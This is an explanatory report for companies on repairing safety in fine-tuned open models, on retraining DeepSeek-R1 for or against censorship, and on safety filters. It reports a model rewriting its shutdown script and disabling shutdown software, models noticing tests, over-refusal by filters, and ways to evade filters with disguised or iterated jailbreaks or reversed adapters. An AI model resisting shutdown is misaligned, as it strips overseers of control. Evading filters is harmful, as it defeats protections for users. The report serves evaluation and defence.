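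Individual models varied even more, and an integrator would learn little about their safety from their descriptions. One Llama-3.2-1B derivative had been trained on a content-safety dataset, yet it scored 14.2 points below the instruct model on resisting harmful requests. Another, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, scored only 1.9 points below.

### How much the adapter restored

The Llama-3.2-1B instruct model scored 55.8 for resisting harmful requests, and its fine-tunes averaged 50.9, which is 4.9 points lower. The adapter raised that average by 8.4 points to 59.3, so gap recovery was 8.4 / 4.9, or about 171%. A figure above 100% means that the fine-tunes with the adapter refused more harmful requests than the instruct model did.

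The average of all four scores was 40.2 for the instruct model, 36.1 for the fine-tunes and 38.4 for the patched fine-tunes. Gap recovery on this measure was therefore 2.3 of 4.1 points, or about 56%. The paper gives 173% and 55%, and the small differences come from rounding. The 55% figure is so much lower mainly because the patch restored none of the 9.5 points of general ability that the fine-tunes had lost.

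A gap recovery of 171% still leaves a score of 59.3, or an average attack success rate of about 41%, because the instruct model was weak on these tests to begin with. The size of the gap depends on which models are in the sample. One of the eight Llama "fine-tunes" was the original base model, which had never had safety training and scored 17.5 points below the instruct model. Without it, the average loss would have been 3.1 points instead of 4.9.

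The patch made some models worse. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on the four-score average. Two of those three had scored higher than the instruct model before the patch, so they had no overall loss to repair. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, almost all the benefit came from one model trained on harmful data, which gained 5.8 points. A programming model gained 0.1, and the other two declined.

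Han and Takahashi also applied RESTA and SafetyLock to the same eight small Llama models:

| Llama-3.2-1B | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tunes, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
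| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

All three repairs raised resistance to harmful requests above the instruct model's level. RESTA and the new adapter had the same overall average, but the adapter restored more refusals of harmful requests, while RESTA slightly reduced over-refusal. An integrator whose customers often ask innocent questions about sensitive subjects might prefer RESTA.

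SafetyLock did badly here, but the comparison may be unfair. Han and Takahashi used one fixed strength for all eight models and did not tune it to their tests. Zhu and colleagues developed the method on models at least eight times larger and adjusted the number of heads for each size. The general-ability score is also not very informative at this scale, since even the instruct model reached only 16.9.

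### Refusals and over-refusal

Zhu and colleagues had reported hardly any over-refusal. With SafetyLock, their model responded normally to 98.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 99.4% without it. But those prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that a model has little reason to refuse. The over-refusal tests in the later study use harmless requests that look dangerous, and there SafetyLock cut the share that the models answered from 30.0% to 16.2%. A repair may therefore barely affect ordinary conversation and still make a model refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

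The furniture retailer's customers mostly ask about sofas and delivery dates, so a modest rise in over-refusal might not matter. It would matter more to a pharmacy or a security firm, whose customers have good reasons to ask about overdoses or malicious code.

How strongly a company applies a repair affects this trade-off. Han and Takahashi tried six ways of extracting and applying the safety direction. One was the standard method from earlier research, which used a single direction for the whole model and set λ to 1. It raised the small Qwen models' cyber score by 26.8 points, but the models answered only 4.6% of harmless requests that looked sensitive, down from 26.3%.

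The over-refusal score also fell more in bigger models. The main version of the adapter lowered it by 2.1 points for Llama-3.2-1B, 4.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. In the 27-billion-weight family, this loss and a 2.5-point fall in general ability outweighed the gains in safety, so the four-score average fell slightly. Size may not be the only reason, because the researchers used λ = 0.4 for the two larger families and 0.2 for the smaller ones, and the largest models came from a different developer than the 8-billion-weight ones.

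A better choice of harmless prompts can ease the trade-off between resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The main version of the method computed its harmless average partly from requests that looked sensitive, and subtracting that average may have made the models less willing to answer such requests. Han and Takahashi replaced those prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions for two models that had responded badly. In a Qwen model tuned on harmful data, this turned a 4.2-point drop in the over-refusal score into a 4.5-point improvement, but the gain in resisting harmful requests shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. With only two models tested, the evidence is not conclusive.

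### Reasons for caution about these results

Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models when choosing the twenty derivatives and deliberately included unsafe ones, so the set is not a random sample of what companies download. Makers had removed the refusals from some of the unsafe models and trained others on harmful data. These models have more room for improvement than a typical business fine-tune, so the average gains may overstate what an ordinary integrator would see.

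The judging is a more serious weakness. The three judge models agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen at random between the two labels. The headline result depends on how the researchers combined the votes. On a slightly smaller set of Llama-3.2-1B models, one judge found a gain of 12.1 points in resisting harmful requests, while each of the other two found a change of −0.1. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the direction of the changes as more informative than their size, but for this family even the direction is in some doubt.

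The prompts for extracting v and for testing it also came from the same benchmarks. No prompt appeared in both groups, but the test prompts still resembled those used to build the patch. The patch might work less well on unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. The tests also used fixed prompts, so they show little about how the patched model would handle an outside attacker who keeps rewriting a jailbreak until it works.

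If the adapter is published, someone could reverse the sign of λ and use it to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi plan to review it for misuse before release. The added risk is probably small, because anyone with the weights can already remove refusals in other ways.

### Researchers' own fine-tunes and models in the wild

Methods tend to perform much better in the papers that introduce them. With SafetyLock, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time in one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, and with RESTA, they succeeded 5.1% of the time after LoRA tuning in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments. On the public Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes, attacks succeeded about 43% of the time on average with either method.

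Much of that difference comes from the tests and the models. The public fine-tunes were much smaller and were tested with jailbreaks and planted instructions as well as plain requests. Under the same conditions, the untouched instruct model had an attack success rate of 44%. On average, both repairs restored the safety that fine-tuning had removed, but they could not make the models much safer than the upstream developer had made them.

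The public models also vary in ways that laboratory fine-tunes may not. Zhu and colleagues found that safety-related activations hardly changed in the models they had tuned themselves, so they expected one set of directions to work on all fine-tuned models. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of public Llama-3.2-1B derivatives with the instruct model's and found similarities from 0.18 to 1.00. Even this measure did not predict which models the patch would help. The content-safety derivative had the lowest similarity and gained 6.5 points overall, while another with a similarity of 0.98 lost 1.8.

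NeWTral has some of the more encouraging evidence from outside the laboratory. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 adapters from a public site and reproduced the reduction in attack success on 12 of them. Whether the method worked depended mainly on whether the translator had been trained to handle the shapes of an adapter's weight matrices, and less on how the adapter had been trained. The tests behind the paper's main claim did not include adapters designed to defeat the translator, so the evidence applies more to careless suppliers than to hostile ones.

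An integrator therefore has to test a repair on its own model before relying on the repair. Han and Takahashi advise companies to compare the model with and without the patch before releasing it, and to treat an untested patch as a stopgap for low-stakes uses. The retailer could run both versions on harmful requests and a few hundred real customer questions, then remove the adapter if the assistant starts refusing ordinary questions, such as how to dispose of a gas heater.

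## What can a company change by retraining a released model?

The repairs described so far return a fine-tuned model to roughly its condition at release. Some companies want to change the released model itself, because it complies with too many harmful requests, avoids political subjects or shows social bias. Retraining can greatly reduce harmful answers and almost eliminate political refusals. It is less reliable at changing the slant of the political answers the model then gives, and there is little evidence on whether it removes social bias.

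DeepSeek-R1, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, is an unusually well-documented case because three teams retrained it for different purposes. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Microsoft and the search company Perplexity each retrained it to reduce censorship. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained it to avoid political subjects more consistently.

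### Censorship in the original model

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored although three other models treated them as safe. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused outright in only 2.7% of cases. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

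The censorship also depended on the task. R1 summarised and translated sensitive articles with no sign of censorship, so a company that needed only translations might have had nothing to repair. But a company that wanted answers to questions did have a problem, even on business subjects. eWeek recounts one example in which R1 dodged a question about Taiwan and Nvidia's share price.

### R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1

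Perplexity released R1-1776, its version of DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 prompts about those topics, each with a factual answer and a reasoning trace in R1's usual style. When it tested the result on 1,000 sensitive prompts, its human and AI judges found no censored answers, whereas the original had censored about 85%.

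GitHub (2025) announced the availability of Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, on 17 April 2025. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes training on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training collection. Microsoft used R1 to generate the reasoning and answers for both sets, which suggests that R1 already contained much of the information it had left out of its answers.

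Microsoft compared all three models on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages, and on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It also ran standard tests of ability.

| Microsoft's test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
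| Attack success rate, final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Attack success rate, reasoning traces | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| School maths in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School maths in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful answers less than half as often as R1, with no general loss of ability. Harmful answers fell from 18.9% to 1.9% for illegal activities and from 35.7% to 14.3% for chemical and biological threats, but only from 51.9% to 38.5% for cybercrime. An integrator worried about malware would still need other protection.

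R1-1776 complied with about 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than R1 did, a difference that could be chance, and its reasoning traces were less harmful than R1's. Perplexity had trained it only on politically sensitive prompts, which left its other refusals about as weak as before. A company can therefore remove censorship without destroying a model's safety training, but doing so doesn't strengthen that training.

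The clearer harm was to multilingual reasoning. R1-1776 lost 8.4 points on Chinese maths problems and almost nothing on English ones. Perplexity's own benchmarks had shown nearly identical ability before and after retraining, so the company could easily have missed this. The cause is unclear, but MAI-DS-R1 did slightly better than R1 in Chinese, so the loss probably came from Perplexity's particular data or training recipe.

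These figures come from Microsoft's own tests of its model against a competitor's. Microsoft says the retrained model, MAI-DS-R1, may still have R1's cultural and demographic biases, invent facts, and produce harmful content in response to adversarial prompts. Its knowledge stops at the same date as R1's. Microsoft advises developers to add filters, monitoring and human review. Its published results include no test of social bias, so they don't show whether the 350,000 examples made the model fairer to different groups of people.

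### Independent tests of R1-1776

Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 on their 10,030 prompts and found no censorship. They then compared 600 of its answers with answers from the original R1, which they had induced to reason first. One AI judge rated the original more factually accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. Microsoft's relevance score might miss such errors because it measures whether an answer addresses the question. A company can therefore make a model less accurate on a subject while training it to speak freely about it.

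Results in Chinese are less favourable. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes a test in which the developer xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for criticism of the Chinese government. R1-1776 refused many of them when they were in Chinese. The test is only suggestive, because Claude translated the requests and xlr8harder could not check the translations. A model's responses to requests for critical essays may also be harder to repair than its answers to the factual questions in most censorship tests.

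The retrained model's reasoning can also follow the Chinese government's position. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, iliang posted a transcript in which R1-1776 reasons in Chinese about whether Taiwan is a country. The reasoning mentions Taiwan's own government and elections but then aims to match the Chinese government's position, and the answer calls Taiwan an inseparable part of China. This is a single conversation, but a test that checked only for refusals would have counted it as a success.

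Some of the remaining censorship came from the way Perplexity ran the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-weight version of R1-1776. When they quantized the model, storing its weights at 8 bits, it refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which it refused at full precision. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been using a quantized version, while its developers had evaluated the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The quantized model refused in English as well as Chinese, so quantization alone would not explain xlr8harder's result.

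All of these tests evaluate written answers to questions. They reveal little about an agent that chooses which sources to read or which parts of a document to leave out.

### Removing refusals without removing slant

A model can answer every question and still favour one side. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) studied two models and "abliterated" copies of them, whose makers had edited the weights to remove the refusal direction. Ko scored their judgements on Taiwan from −1 (the position of the People's Republic of China) to +1 (the position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name).

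In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model, abliteration removed every refusal about the events of 1989 and raised the scores by 0.21 to 0.34. The edited model still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Before any outside edit, the other model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company NVIDIA, gave the Taiwan statement a 91% probability of being true in the Simplified characters used in mainland China and 6% in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. Abliteration barely changed Nemotron's scores.

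The slant probably comes partly from the training text. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that passages on Taiwan in Simplified characters used mainland framing 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. NVIDIA also lists training data that it generated with Chinese models, but the effect of that data on the slant is unknown. An integrator can't rerun pretraining to correct either influence, but it can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A four-sentence prompt raised the abliterated Qwen's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. This is far cheaper than retraining for a company that already knows which subjects matter, although the underlying tendency stays in the weights.

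Fine-tuning can do more than abliteration when the facts are already in the model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, trained censored Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the relevant facts before training and 73% after. Even training on ordinary Alpaca data made the models more truthful, perhaps because fine-tuning weakens censorship much as it weakens safety training. None of the methods they tried eliminated false answers.

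A retraining set built around Chinese topics may also be too narrow. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that models sometimes recite China's official positions when asked about human rights or opposition parties in other countries. Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, and the effect was stronger in languages other than English. But in a small test described in Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*, Qwen followed the Chinese leadership's priorities more closely in English than in Chinese. A company therefore has to test every language its product uses, with questions about countries other than China.

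### Retraining in the other direction

Huawei and Zhejiang University used the same basic approach to make R1 more politically cautious. Chinese regulators require public AI models to reflect "socialist values". Baptista reported for Reuters in September 2025 that they retrained the model on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, with no apparent involvement from DeepSeek. Huawei called the result, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, "nearly 100% successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive matters. The developers released it openly on several platforms, according to TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*.

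According to Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Model ‘Nearly 100% Successful’ at Avoiding Controversial Topics*, Huawei retrained a DeepSeek model to avoid such topics and reported a performance loss of only about 1%. Like other trained refusals, this behavior is vulnerable to jailbreaks, and its success rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests as role-play or challenges.

Fine-tuning can add censorship to a model with very little data. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on maths and science tests hardly fell. Some of the censorship spread to other Chinese political subjects. An integrator that trains on another model's answers could import a political slant this way without noticing.

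Larger amounts of training text can change a model's opinions as well as its willingness to answer. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 64,000 additional examples of state-scripted text. The model called China an autocracy before the retraining and democratic afterward.

Huawei and Microsoft both presented their changes as safety improvements, and their training goals overlapped. DeepSeek-R1-Safe is also meant to avoid toxic speech and incitement to crime, so a company that adopts it for those protections gets the political avoidance too. Whether that avoidance is a repair or a defect depends on the customer and the law. It may be required to do business in China, but it would make the model much less useful to a foreign news service.

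Other governments have political requirements too. Gizmodo points to an American executive order that requires models sold to the federal government to reject concepts such as "systemic racism". Choosing a test also involves judgement. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, proposes using the Republic of China's constitution as the reference for factual questions about Taiwan, a standard Beijing would reject. Attack success rates raise fewer such disputes, because most companies agree that a model should not help someone make a chemical weapon.

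### Commercial use and ageing

Perplexity offered the retrained R1-1776 through its Sonar platform, and OpenRouter's *Perplexity* page for 2026 still lists a paid product, Sonar Reasoning Pro, as "powered by DeepSeek R1". The listing includes no safety results and no indication of whether the product uses the retrained version. Feedbagel's *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size* reports that another company, Multiverse, cut R1 to less than half its size and tested the smaller model on politically sensitive questions, with GPT-5 as the judge.

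A model maker's published safety work can leave large gaps. NVIDIA discloses that it tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt for unwanted bias only in English, so a customer building a Chinese-language service would have to run its own bias tests in Chinese.

A retrained model also becomes outdated quickly. Six weeks after MAI-DS-R1 appeared, *DeepSeek’s updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* (Wiggers, 2025) reported on tests of DeepSeek's next version of R1. Customers who wanted the new version's better maths and coding could not get them from Microsoft's or Perplexity's existing weights. Someone would have had to retrain the new model, and most integrators cannot train a model of this size.

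Hosts have since dropped both models. No provider on the OpenRouter gateway has served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page, and the reseller BazaarLink retired Perplexity's model on 1 May 2026, according to its *R1 1776* page. An integrator can still run downloaded copies but would be maintaining a model whose knowledge ends in 2024.

Newer DeepSeek models need different repairs from older ones. *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request but complied at least 98% of the time when simple jailbreaks were used. Microsoft's 110,000 safety examples might add little to its refusal of plain requests, so a company starting from this model would do better to focus on jailbreaks. If the company keeps its training examples and test questions, it can still reuse them for the next version.

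## How much can input and output filters replace?

Filters can stop much of the plainly harmful content that weakened refusals let through. They do far worse when a harmful request looks like an ordinary business request, and they cannot improve a poor answer. Their main advantage for an integrator is that they don't change the model's weights, so the furniture retailer can retrain its adapter or switch to a newer model and keep the same filter.

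### How a filter works

An input filter checks the customer's message, an output filter checks the model's answer, and some filters check both together. Each filter scores the text against a policy that describes what to block. If the score is above a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the text or replaces it with a fixed refusal.

Many filters are themselves small language models. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe one that produces a one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". If the model gives those two words raw scores of s and u, the probability of "unsafe" is

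p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ).

With u = 2 and s = 1, p is about 0.73. This filter labels a message unsafe whenever p is above 0.5, so it would flag this one. A company that raised the threshold to 0.8 would let the message through. The filter would then annoy fewer honest customers but miss more harmful requests.

A filter that relies on alarming words may block a customer who asks how quickly a sofa would burn, yet let through a dangerous request in polite language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training sets with too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

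### Open filters and cloud filters

An integrator can download a filter just as it downloads a model. *TRACE* (2026) and *Bielik Guard* (2026) describe the established filter families, and Oblakov and colleagues cover several released in 2026.

| Filter | Size in billions of weights | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 (Meta) | 1, 8 and 12 | A fixed list of hazards |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 and 9 | A fixed list of hazards |
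| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 2 to 8 | Harmful content, social bias, jailbreaks, and whether an answer matches the documents behind it |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 and 8 | A fixed list in 119 languages, with a middle verdict of "controversial" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 and 120 | A policy that the integrator writes |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2026) | 0.6 and 8 | Standard hazards plus the integrator's own categories |
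| Shieldstral (2026) | 3 | Text and images, against written policies |

Filters that accept a written policy suit companies with unusual rules. The retailer could tell gpt-oss-safeguard to block advice on repairing gas heaters, which a general list of hazards would probably not cover. But it would have to write the whole policy, because OpenAI supplies no default, as *AprielGuard* (2025) points out.

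Companies that run a model in the cloud can often switch on the host's filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes the filters on three large, unnamed platforms. All three screen for harmful content and jailbreaks, let the customer add banned words or topics, and offer several levels of strictness. They can also block or redact personal data and check answers against reference documents.

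Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Its researchers set every safety filter on three platforms to its strictest setting and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks. The first platform's input filters blocked 53% of the jailbreaks and 0.1% of the harmless prompts. The second's blocked 91% of the jailbreaks and 0.6% of the harmless prompts, while the third's blocked almost the same share of jailbreaks (92%) but 13.1% of the harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts the third platform blocked, 95 were maths questions. The tests date from before March 2025, and the platforms may have changed considerably since.

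The output filters caught at most two of the jailbreaks on any platform, but the underlying model had often already refused, which left the filter nothing to block. An integrator whose fine-tuning has weakened refusals would depend much more on the output filter, and Unit 42 warns that such filters may be unreliable when the model's own safety training fails.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

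Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares an open-weight model with and without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, designed the tests and ran them through an API, and says that DeepSeek could not review or change the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, of which 16 test dangerous capabilities, 13 test behaviour and 7 test resistance to attack.

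The most widely reported result concerns shutdown. In *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, Faisal (2026) explains that the model worked in an environment with a script that would switch it off when it finished a task. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working. Concordia AI confirms press reports that the model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The cases were designed to provoke this behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

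It is doubtful that a content filter caused the drop. Concordia AI's summary contrasts unguarded use with a "guarded API" but does not describe the guardrails, which could include standing instructions to the model as well as classifiers. A plain instruction can have an effect at least this large. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, ran a similar test on a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. That model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when researchers told it to allow shutdown.

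Both groups also found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Faisal puts the share at 80% of the unguarded runs in Concordia AI's shutdown test. An integrator worried about the model editing the script would do better to deny it permission to do so, because that limit holds whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

The jailbreak results are more informative about filtering. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. The guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study.

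According to Faisal, DeepSeek supplied the guardrails, so if the retailer runs V4 Pro on its own machines, it starts from the unguarded figures. To get near the guarded figures, it would have to build its own protection, which might work better or worse than DeepSeek's.

### Detection of unfamiliar attacks

Published accuracy figures for open filters are often too optimistic. *Bielik Guard* quotes an F1 score of 0.939 for Llama Guard 3 on English answers. F1 combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. *RealGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival filter, reports an average F1 of 0.651 for the same model across several collections of answers, ranging from 0.449 to 0.904. Llama Guard 4, the later and larger version, scored 0.644.

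In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open filters, none of them his own, on 1,445 English prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but he wrote 145 himself, nearly all of them harmful requests phrased in the language of business, research or security audits. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts on each group.

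| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Correct on public attack collections | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
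| Llama Guard 3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public prompts but scored 57 points lower on the new ones. According to Young, its makers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, or it may have learned only the style of those prompts.

The new prompts are also harder to judge. In one, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to the company's supplier database. An honest supplier might send the same message, so a filter that blocked it would inconvenience legitimate users. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because there are only 145 such prompts, all from one author.

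Young recommends choosing filters that lose little accuracy on new prompts, and names Llama Guard 3-1B as a possible choice because its accuracy fell by only 9.9 points. That advice looks wrong for this filter, because *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it flagged about 45% of both unsafe and safe texts. This is no better than chance, and a filter at that level has little accuracy to lose when the prompts change.

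Zhao and colleagues drew safety rules from 17 regulatory sources and wrote test requests in 13 language settings. Some requests broke a rule openly, while others broke the same rule in the style of a professional or bureaucratic enquiry. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44% of the open violations and 4% of the disguised ones. gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion weights, caught 94% and 72%. Its rate on the disguised requests fell to 43% when the researchers added text designed to fool filters.

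The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the researchers gave it the relevant rule along with each request. Qwen3Guard had only its fixed list, which may not contain many of the rules. The result is still useful evidence for integrators that a written policy can matter more than a good general filter. But the retailer's policy would have to cover every rule at once, and finding the rule that applies is probably harder than checking one already selected. Zhao and colleagues also built a competing filter, which did best in their tests.

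An attacker can also download an open filter and rewrite a jailbreak in private until it passes. The retailer would see only the final, successful attempt in its logs. Oblakov and colleagues did not test their filter against such attacks. A private policy or a filter fine-tuned on the company's own examples would make these attacks harder to prepare, though the attacker could still experiment on the live product.

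A filter can itself produce harmful text. Young found that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the disinformation or manipulation scripts the prompt had requested. An integrator can contain this fault with software that accepts only the expected verdicts and never shows customers any other output from the filter.

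### Language gaps

A filter that works in English may fail in another language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested filters on requests to write about false claims. The filters should have flagged every request, but Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Its rate in other languages was often above 30% to 50%, so it still missed many requests in most of them.

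Filters can catch more attacks in another language than in English. Oblakov and colleagues tested fifteen filters on the same 4,417 attacks in English and Russian. Llama Guard 4 caught 66% in English and 53% in Russian, but Qwen3Guard-8B caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian. The maker's advertised language support is a poor guide to either result.

Typing mistakes can also cause filters to flag harmless requests. Oblakov and colleagues' own filter wrongly flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests in Russian, but 26.2% when the same kind of request looked as though someone had typed it with the wrong keyboard layout. They work for the company that makes the filter, so the unflattering figure is perhaps the more believable one. A retailer with Russian-speaking customers would have to include such mistakes in its tests, because honest people often make them.

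### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Harmful requests are rare in most products, so even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Only 8.7% of the blocked requests are harmful.

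Better detection hardly helps. If the filter caught 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, only 9.0% of its blocks would be correct. If it caught 95% but wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, about 66% of its blocks would be correct. Integrators should therefore check the false-alarm rate first, and it can be high in open filters. At the rates Young measured for Qwen3Guard-8B, fewer than one block in a hundred would be correct.

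A second filter can help in one of two ways, depending on how the company combines the verdicts. The table assumes that the second filter has the same basic error rates as the first.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Block only if both flag, with unrelated mistakes | about 903 | about 100 | 90% |
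| Block only if both flag, but the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | about 903 | 1,998 | 31% |
| Block if either flags, with unrelated mistakes | about 998 | about 19,880 | 4.8% |

Blocking a request only when both filters flag it removes most of the false alarms but lets about 47 more harmful requests through. It also takes little extra compute, because the second filter processes only the 10,940 requests that the first one flagged, so the retailer can use a larger and slower model for that step. Blocking a request when either filter flags it catches almost all harmful requests but doubles the number of customers wrongly turned away.

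Filters tend to miss some of the same attacks, so combining them usually helps less than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a small input filter reduced successful attacks by 54.0% and a much larger one by 70.1%. Together they reduced successful attacks by 82.3%, compared with about 86% if their misses had been unrelated. Four filters together achieved a 95.4% reduction but lowered the system's usefulness score by 11.5%.

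The right filter setup depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a retailer's filter wrongly blocks a question about a delivery, the customer might phone support staff instead, but a medical service might prefer to pass doubtful messages to a person.

### Delay and computing cost

Open filters are fast enough for most conversations. The fifteen that Oblakov and colleagues timed had median delays of 14 to 243 milliseconds. Filter size explains only part of the difference, since their own filter took 14 milliseconds with one software configuration and 33 with another.

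Delays matter more for an agent, which may call a filter at every step. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) set a target of under 100 milliseconds per check. Smaller filters could meet that target but blocked too many legitimate requests, so the paper chose a 30-billion-parameter model that took 150 milliseconds. At that speed, an agent that makes 40 checks in sequence would spend six seconds waiting for its filter.

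Filtering can add substantially to computing costs if a large classifier reads everything. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers for its closed Claude models, trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reports an overhead of roughly 1% for a later version, which refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real use.

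Most of the saving in computing power comes from running a lightweight check first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a probe, a very simple classifier, reads the activations the model has already computed. A separate small language model then examines the exchanges the probe flags as suspicious. For conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, this combination was more robust than the small model alone and used about a hundredth of the computing power. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews other research that uses probes as a first check.

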